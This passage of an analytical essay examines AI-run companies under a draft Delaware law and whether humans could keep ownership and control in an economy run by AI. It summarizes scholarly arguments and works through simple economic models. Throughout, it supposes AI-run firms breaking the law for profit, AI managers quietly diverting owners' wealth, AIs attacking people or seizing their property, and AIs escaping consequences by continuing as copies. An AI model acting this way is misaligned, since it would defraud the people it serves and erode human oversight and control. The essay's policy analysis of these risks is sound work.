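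Hoel and Aguirre also argue that an AI-run company would break the law whenever the expected profit exceeded the expected fine. Suppose a fraud would earn $1 million and carry a 20% chance of a $4 million fine. The expected fine is $800,000, so the fraud pays. A human manager would also have to consider a 20% chance of prison. And if the company had only $200,000, its expected loss from the fine would be at most $40,000.

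*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) expresses less concern about AI-run companies, because a government can dissolve any company it has created. Dissolution works well against one company but badly against a thousand in another country. But courts can often reverse transfers made to dodge a debt, and a new company is of little use without a bank account. Banks have to check who is behind a customer, so they are probably a better place than the company registry to stop such a group. Hoel and Aguirre seem to agree, since they suggest using international anti-money-laundering standards to cut these companies off from banks.

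Hoel and Aguirre also want every company to have at least one identifiable person with real control over it and responsibility for what it does. Delaware's draft partly meets this demand. Each AIC has a member with the power to shut it down, but that member may be another company, and the person that company names to act for it doesn't have to answer for what the AIC does. Hoel and Aguirre admit they don't know how to stop people from taking money to be the responsible person in name only.

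### How splitting up weakens liability

Claudio Zucca, an economist at the European Investment Bank, examines a problem that can arise without a foreign registry or fraud. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) outlines the argument. Because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, an owner can divide a business among many of them and give each very little money.

For example, an owner might have 100 delivery machines, each with a 1% chance a year of causing $1 million of harm. Maintenance costing $5,000 per machine would prevent that harm, and it is worth doing because the expected harm is $10,000 per machine.

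If one company with $2 million owns all the machines, it can expect about one accident a year and can usually pay for it. Allowing for the years when it can't, skipping maintenance would cost it about $9,000 per machine, so it pays the $5,000 for maintenance. But if each machine belongs to its own company with $100,000, an accident costs the owner at most $100,000. The expected loss is then only $1,000 per machine, so the owner skips the maintenance, even though the hundred small companies together have five times as much capital as the single large one.

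Delaware's draft sets a minimum capital amount for each AIC, but an owner could split a business among several AICs. Each can have only one member, but the same member can own more than one. During the trial, the committee could turn down applicants who split up their business this way. After the trial, Zucca's remedy would be to add up liability across all the companies that one owner controls.

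Companies that run on the same AI model can also fail together, as might happen if copies of one model managed a thousand factories. Only the developer can fix a defect in the model, but under current rules the developer pays for only a small fraction of the harm. Capital rules may not help much. Insurance regulators, for example, often require enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Such a rule may require no extra capital for a defect that would ruin every company at once, but only about once in 500 years, so a developer who prevented it would gain almost nothing. Zucca wants developers to be liable for the harm their models' defects cause and to hold enough capital to pay for it.

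Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, adds that capital rules influence an AI only if it lasts long enough to lose the money, cares about money, and keeps it where the law can reach it. An AI that can abandon one company and continue as a copy may not meet the first condition. In an AIC, the member has a reason to care about the money even if the AI doesn't.

### A reason to keep the peace

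Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein come to nearly the opposite conclusion from Hoel and Aguirre. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they expect advanced AI systems to have goals that people don't share, leading to competition that could turn violent. They argue that giving AI systems rights to own property, make contracts and sue would make violence less likely.

In a simple game theory model, people and an AI each get 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side gets 1 more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1 instead of 3.

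If the two sides can trade, each can sell the other side what it makes more cheaply, which adds 2 to what each gets from peace. If one side is peaceful, the other now gets 5 from peace and only 4 from attacking. Trade requires rights, because the AI won't work today for payment next month if people can refuse to pay.

Even then, peace isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. The argument also depends on trade being worth more than conquest. If an AI could gain 10 by attacking, or if people had so little to sell that trade added only 0.5, it would attack anyway. These conditions are most likely to fail for the most capable systems, which matter most.

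The property also has to be secure. At a discount rate of 5%, a claim worth 100 if it lasts forever is worth about 9 if it ends after two years, as an AIC's trial would. An AI with that little to lose has less reason to keep the peace. So the power to dissolve an AI's company at any time, which reassures people worried about control, weakens the incentive that Salib and Goldstein want to create. Delaware's trial wouldn't test their idea in any case, because the company owns the property, its member owns the profits, and the AI owns nothing.

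### What an AI could get from these routes

An AIC lets a human own more than they can manage. The AI does the daily work, while the member has to watch the company's capital and stated purpose. The AI, however, has to work on the company full time. It could give each company as little attention as an index fund manager does only if the AIC held shares in other companies.

The AI could make the company do anything within its stated purpose until the member objected. If courts accepted Bayern's LLC, it would give the AI more freedom, since it would have no member to object. A nominee would follow the AI's instructions for as long as the nominee chose to.

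An AI that wanted money for its own goals could lose the entire return from an AIC. The member can decide to pay out profits, as the agent can, so the AI couldn't stop the member from taking everything above the required capital. An honest nominee might charge a small fee, but a nominee who stayed honest only out of self-interest would need the whole income. A wallet costs very little to run, but a single theft could empty it.

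The member could end an AIC in a day, and Delaware's secretary of state could order it dissolved on "reasonable grounds" to believe it was harming the public interest. A developer running the model could withdraw it without any such grounds. This would leave the AIC without a manager, and the member would then have 30 days to appoint another AI.

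## Human shareholders in an economy run by AI

Delaware's draft would let people own companies that AI systems manage. If most of the economy came to work this way, people could stop working and live on dividends and rent. As passive owners, they might be taken advantage of by the AI managers.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that owning capital wouldn't keep people in charge, even if they owned everything at the start and nobody used force. He gives five reasons.

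### How the owners of everything could lose their lead

The most valuable kind of capital can change. Before the Industrial Revolution it was farmland. Factories and railways then earned much more, and many of the people who built them had owned little land. AI could make computing power, or AI systems themselves, the most valuable capital. Owning most of today's houses and shops wouldn't give anyone a share of that capital.

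Diversifying through an index fund may not protect human shareholders, because index funds hold established companies and Millidge expects most of the growth to come from new ones. Nobody can buy a piece of every startup, and a startup that needs little money has no reason to sell many shares. Private companies held 19% of American corporate capital in 2025, up from 8% in 2000 (Trammell and Patel, 2025, *Capital in the 22nd Century*).

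Newcomers also capture some of the value because investors don't know what each new project is worth. In a simple example, AI systems propose many projects that cost 100 each. Half will return 120 and half 130, and only the AIs know which are which. Investors who demand 130 lose the weaker projects, so they earn more by demanding 120 from every project. The AIs then keep 10 from each of the better projects, or a fifth of all the gains, even though the investors own all the capital and act together. Feudal landlords lost much less this way, because they knew roughly what a field would yield and set the rent to match.

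The newcomers can then invest what they kept. Each round of investment increases their share and dilutes the original owners' share, and the rounds come sooner when the economy grows faster.

Millidge's last reason is that managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would also think faster and coordinate better with each other. So he expects people to lose practical control of companies well before they lose ownership.

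Millidge thinks people would probably live much better than they do now, even as their share of the economy shrank towards zero.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Millidge's main historical evidence is that landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and political power when the Industrial Revolution began, but lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years.

The figures for land support him. The economist Thomas Piketty estimated that farmland fell from nearly two-thirds of Britain's wealth in the early 1700s to less than 2% today. A family that kept all its farmland over that period would still have lost nearly all of its share of the country's wealth.

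But many aristocrats did well for a long time. The Duke of Bridgewater built a canal in the 1760s to carry coal from his mines to Manchester, and the Grosvenor family became enormously rich as London spread over its fields. The historian William Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of Britain's richest people until about 1880, a century after industrialisation began.

Aristocrats were also less free to adapt than modern shareholders are. Until Parliament changed the law in 1882, family settlements often prevented an heir from selling the estate. Trammell and Patel mention such arrangements as a way to keep descendants from squandering a fortune, but the settlements also made it harder to sell wheat fields and buy railway shares.

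Politics also contributed to the landowners' decline. Parliament taxed large estates more heavily from 1894 and took away most of the House of Lords' power to block laws in 1911. In France and Russia, revolutionaries took the land. So the comparison is good evidence that an owning class can lose its lead, but it doesn't show that dilution alone would be enough.

### Losing 1% at a time

Millidge argues that owners would fall behind even if they kept 99% of the value in each round of growth. If they keep a fraction *k* of their share each round, they have *k*^*n* of their original share after *n* rounds. With *k* = 0.99, their share halves after about 69 rounds.

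| Share kept in each round | Rounds until owners hold half | Share left after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 95% | 14 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1 | almost nothing |

This assumes the leak applies to everything the owners have. If it applies only to new wealth, they lose ground more slowly. Suppose the economy doubles in each round and the owners keep 99% of the growth on what they own. If they start with the whole economy, worth 100, they end the first round with 199 out of 200, or 99.5%. Their share would fall to half after about 138 rounds.

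But Millidge thinks established owners probably get less than half of the new value even today. If they got exactly half and the economy doubled each round, their share would fall to 75%, then 56%, then 42%. They would still be more than three times as rich as when they started, because the economy would be eight times as large.

The formula gives time in rounds, so the number of years depends on how fast the economy grows. At 3% growth an economy takes about 23 years to double, so 138 doublings would take more than 3,000 years. If the economy doubled every year, they would take 138 years.

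How much people and AIs spend can matter more than how much capital leaks from people to AIs. AIs that start with 1% of all capital, earn 10% a year on it and reinvest everything would own half after about 99 years, even with no leak, if people earn the same return but spend half of it. If instead people reinvested everything and AIs spent half of their returns on running themselves, the AIs' share would level off at about 22%, even if 1% of people's capital leaked to them each year.

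A tax could also return some of the wealth to people. If 1% of people's share passed to AIs in each round and a government returned 2% of the AIs' share, people's share would settle at two-thirds of the economy.

All of these calculations assume that AIs can own things. People who found companies today keep a large part of the gains. But Trammell and Patel point out that an AI founder would itself be capital, and its owner would collect the founder's share. Delaware's draft has the same arrangement, since the AI manager owns nothing. Wealth would then pass from some people to others, and AIs could take it only by using their control of companies to divert money, as Russian managers did.

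### The case for a growing share

Trammell and Patel expect capital owners to do better than ever. Until now, capital has needed workers. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers pile up, each one earns its owner less and wages rise. This is why capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. If robots could do every job without workers, owners could keep adding robots without making them much less useful, and capital's share of income would approach 100%.

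Nearly everything would then go to the people who were richest at the start, saved the most and took the right amount of risk. Most people aren't in that group. About 42% of Americans own no shares, and the poorer half of American households owns about 1% of the shares held by households. So human shareholders could keep the whole economy while most humans got nothing from it. Trammell and Patel propose a steep tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners can't avoid it by moving their capital.

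The essay drew several replies in January 2026. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) separated its claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero from its claim that a global tax on capital is then essentially the only way to limit inequality. The claim about labour matters to shareholders because people who still earn wages can rebuild their savings after a loss.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (2026), accepted the arithmetic in Trammell and Patel's essay but listed assumptions it leaves unstated, including that people remain the main owners of capital and that everyone continues to respect property. If AIs may own capital, he expects them to end up with all of it. That follows from Trammell and Patel's reasoning, since an AI that never needs to spend its income on living well would be the ideal saver. If AIs may not own capital, he thinks they will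 find it very hard to do business. In a reply on Stratechery, *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology writer Ben Thompson found it odd to imagine that the property laws of 2025 would still apply to AI with such fantastic abilities.

### A state that no longer needs people

A share is worth little unless a state enforces the owner's rights. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have looked after people partly because they needed them to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and run the courts and government offices. AI could replace people in all of these roles. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies loses less by neglecting its citizens, and AI police wouldn't refuse an order to fire on a crowd unless someone had designed them to refuse.

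Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil money, whose governments tend to depend less on their citizens and listen to them less. Norway is an exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But its government still needs Norwegians to staff its army and courts.

The law could become too complicated for people to use. If AIs wrote the statutes and judged the cases, a shareholder might have a valid claim but be unable to tell whether a court had treated it fairly.

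Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but have less and less say over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AIs outbid them for land and energy. Even someone whose dividends triple may be unable to afford food and housing if those cost ten times as much.

This complicates the tax that would return wealth to people. If most people lived on government payments, the government would have power over them and they would have little over it. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful, arguing that taxing the rich becomes easier once nobody needs a reward for working hard, and that people's power can come from what they could destroy as well as from what they produce. Kulveit replied that people's capacity for useful violence would shrink too, and Mowshowitz agrees. A man-made virus,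 for example, threatens people much more than it threatens a government that runs on machines.

### Why AIs might respect human claims

The economist Robin Hanson thinks shared law could protect people in an economy run by AI. In a 2009 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he compares the future to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has no skills to sell, so the local people's respect for property matters most. If AIs keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with humans, he expects people to live comfortably on their "retirement income" for a long time. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* he adds that AIs would have no more reason to kill us than we have to kill retirees, provided they become powerful gradually and obey the law at each step.

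Econlib (2016) called a later version of this argument, in Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, "much weaker than it looks". One weakness is that workers who respect pensions expect to grow old themselves, but no AI expects to become human.

Guive Assadi answers this in *The case for AI property rights*. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of property, when they could change the constitution and would easily win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing.

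AIs would have the same worry, because newer models will make them obsolete too. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Filan (2026), Assadi says that an AI that can no longer find work but still has its savings would be "in exactly the same position as the humans". So AIs that plan to keep existing after they become obsolete have a reason to oppose a rule that takes property from those who are no longer useful. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument for AI rights, this argument doesn't require AIs to want anything that people make.

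The formula for a claim at risk shows when such a worry would be enough to deter AIs from seizing people's property. Suppose people own 5% of the economy and AIs own the rest. Seizing people's share would make the AIs about 5% richer. But if it also raised each AI's own yearly risk of losing everything from 1% to 1.5%, then at a discount rate of 5% the AIs' claims would lose nearly 8% of their value, leaving them worse off. If people owned 20%, seizing it would make the AIs 25% richer, which would outweigh that loss. In this example people are safe only if they own less than about 8%, so the dilution that Millidge describes would give AIs less reason to seize their property.

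The argument fails if AIs can take people's property without making other AIs fear for their own. Filan suggested that AIs might protect only the useful, including any AI that still did some work. Assadi replied that any AI could one day stop being useful. Filan also pointed out that AIs might be easier to upgrade than people, and so might never become obsolete. A powerful AI could also run more copies of itself on the computers it seized, which gives it a reason for conquest that the 49 states don't have.

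Assadi accepts that his argument wouldn't apply to a single AI that overtook everyone else, or to AIs that could coordinate almost perfectly. His historical evidence is mixed. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948, but British settlers in Tasmania took everything from people with far simpler technology and no shared legal system. Assadi concludes that people are safer if AIs join the existing economy gradually. He also cites the Soviet attempt to abolish private property from 1918, when industrial output fell by 80%. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so the seizures can't have caused the whole collapse.

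Mowshowitz expects AIs to respect each other's property while taking ours, as stronger groups have often done to rich minorities. Hanson recognized this danger in *Chalmers Reply #2* and recommended making the difference between "them" and "us" less prominent. But it is hard to think of a clearer distinction than the one between people and software, and AIs might be able to take human property together without starting to fear each other.

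### Rich, but not in charge

Owning shares might take almost none of a human shareholder's attention, because an AI adviser could choose the investments and vote the shares. Even with close attention, though, the shareholder might be unable to tell whether the adviser was any good. A second AI could check the first, but the shareholder would then have to trust the second.

A shareholder could still make a company pay dividends, at least while courts enforced the company's rules. Shareholders together could also replace one AI manager with another, though they would find it hard to tell which was better. They probably could not direct the company themselves.

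Nobody knows how much new wealth would fail to reach shareholders. It could be 1% or more than half, and shareholders could keep getting richer either way. Managers could take a company from its shareholders gradually, as Jack Ma did with Alipay. A state that no longer needed its citizens could take everything at once, and so could a group of AIs that no longer feared their own property would be taken next.

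### The same test for an AI owner

An AI that held small stakes in thousands of companies would depend on managers and courts, as human shareholders do. Anyone who expects AI managers to dispossess human shareholders should also doubt that the AI's ownership is secure, unless something about the AI makes its position different.

Much of Millidge's argument applies to any owner, including an AI. A new kind of capital can overtake an AI's old holdings, a private company can turn away an AI investor, and a 1% leak compounds at the same rate for any owner. An AI might reinvest more than most people do, but so could a patient human family or a charitable trust.

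An AI owner could monitor companies more easily than a human shareholder, but the advantage is smaller than it seems. An AI could read the records of every company it partly owned, if the companies let it. A person could hire an AI to do the same reading but would have to trust it, while an AI owner could rely on its own judgment. Even then, knowing about a problem doesn't give an owner the power to fix it. Arm China's directors knew what their chief executive was doing and still couldn't remove him.

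Retaliation helps less. An AI might threaten to attack the computers of a manager who cheated it, but punishing people outside the law would give everyone else a reason to stop protecting the AI's property. An AI powerful enough to do without that protection would have little need for the shares.

The ability to take over management matters most for limiting how much a manager can take from an owner. If replacing a bad manager costs a human owner 15 a year, the manager can take almost 15 before the owner has a reason to act. If an AI owner could install a copy of itself for 3, the manager could safely take only almost 3, and the AI would rarely have to carry out its threat to replace the manager. Human shareholders in an economy run by AI couldn't make this threat, because they couldn't do the job. But the AI would need enough votes to appoint the manager, which small stakes don't provide,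 and it would have to stay good enough to do the work.

Other differences favour people. Courts recognise people as owners, and people can retrain an AI manager or switch it off, which no AI shareholder could do to a human manager.

| Owner and managers | Can the owner follow what managers do? | Could the owner do their job? | Do courts recognise the owner today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with AI managers | Only with another AI's help | No | Yes |
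| A capable AI, with human managers | Probably, if it can see the records | Yes | No |
| An older AI, with newer AI managers | Less and less | Less and less | No |

Someone can, without contradiction, expect AI managers to push human shareholders aside and still think that a capable AI could keep its shares in companies run by people. Unlike those shareholders, the AI could run the companies itself if it had to, so its stakes would be passive only by choice. This ability wouldn't protect it from newer AIs, and an AI that expected to own things for centuries would have to plan for them.

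Hanson's argument, if it is right, applies to AI owners as well as human ones. If the law protects owners who can no longer do anything useful, an AI could safely keep buying passive stakes long after it had reached the limit of what it could run. It would also have good reason to leave people's property alone, because its own claims would depend on the same law.
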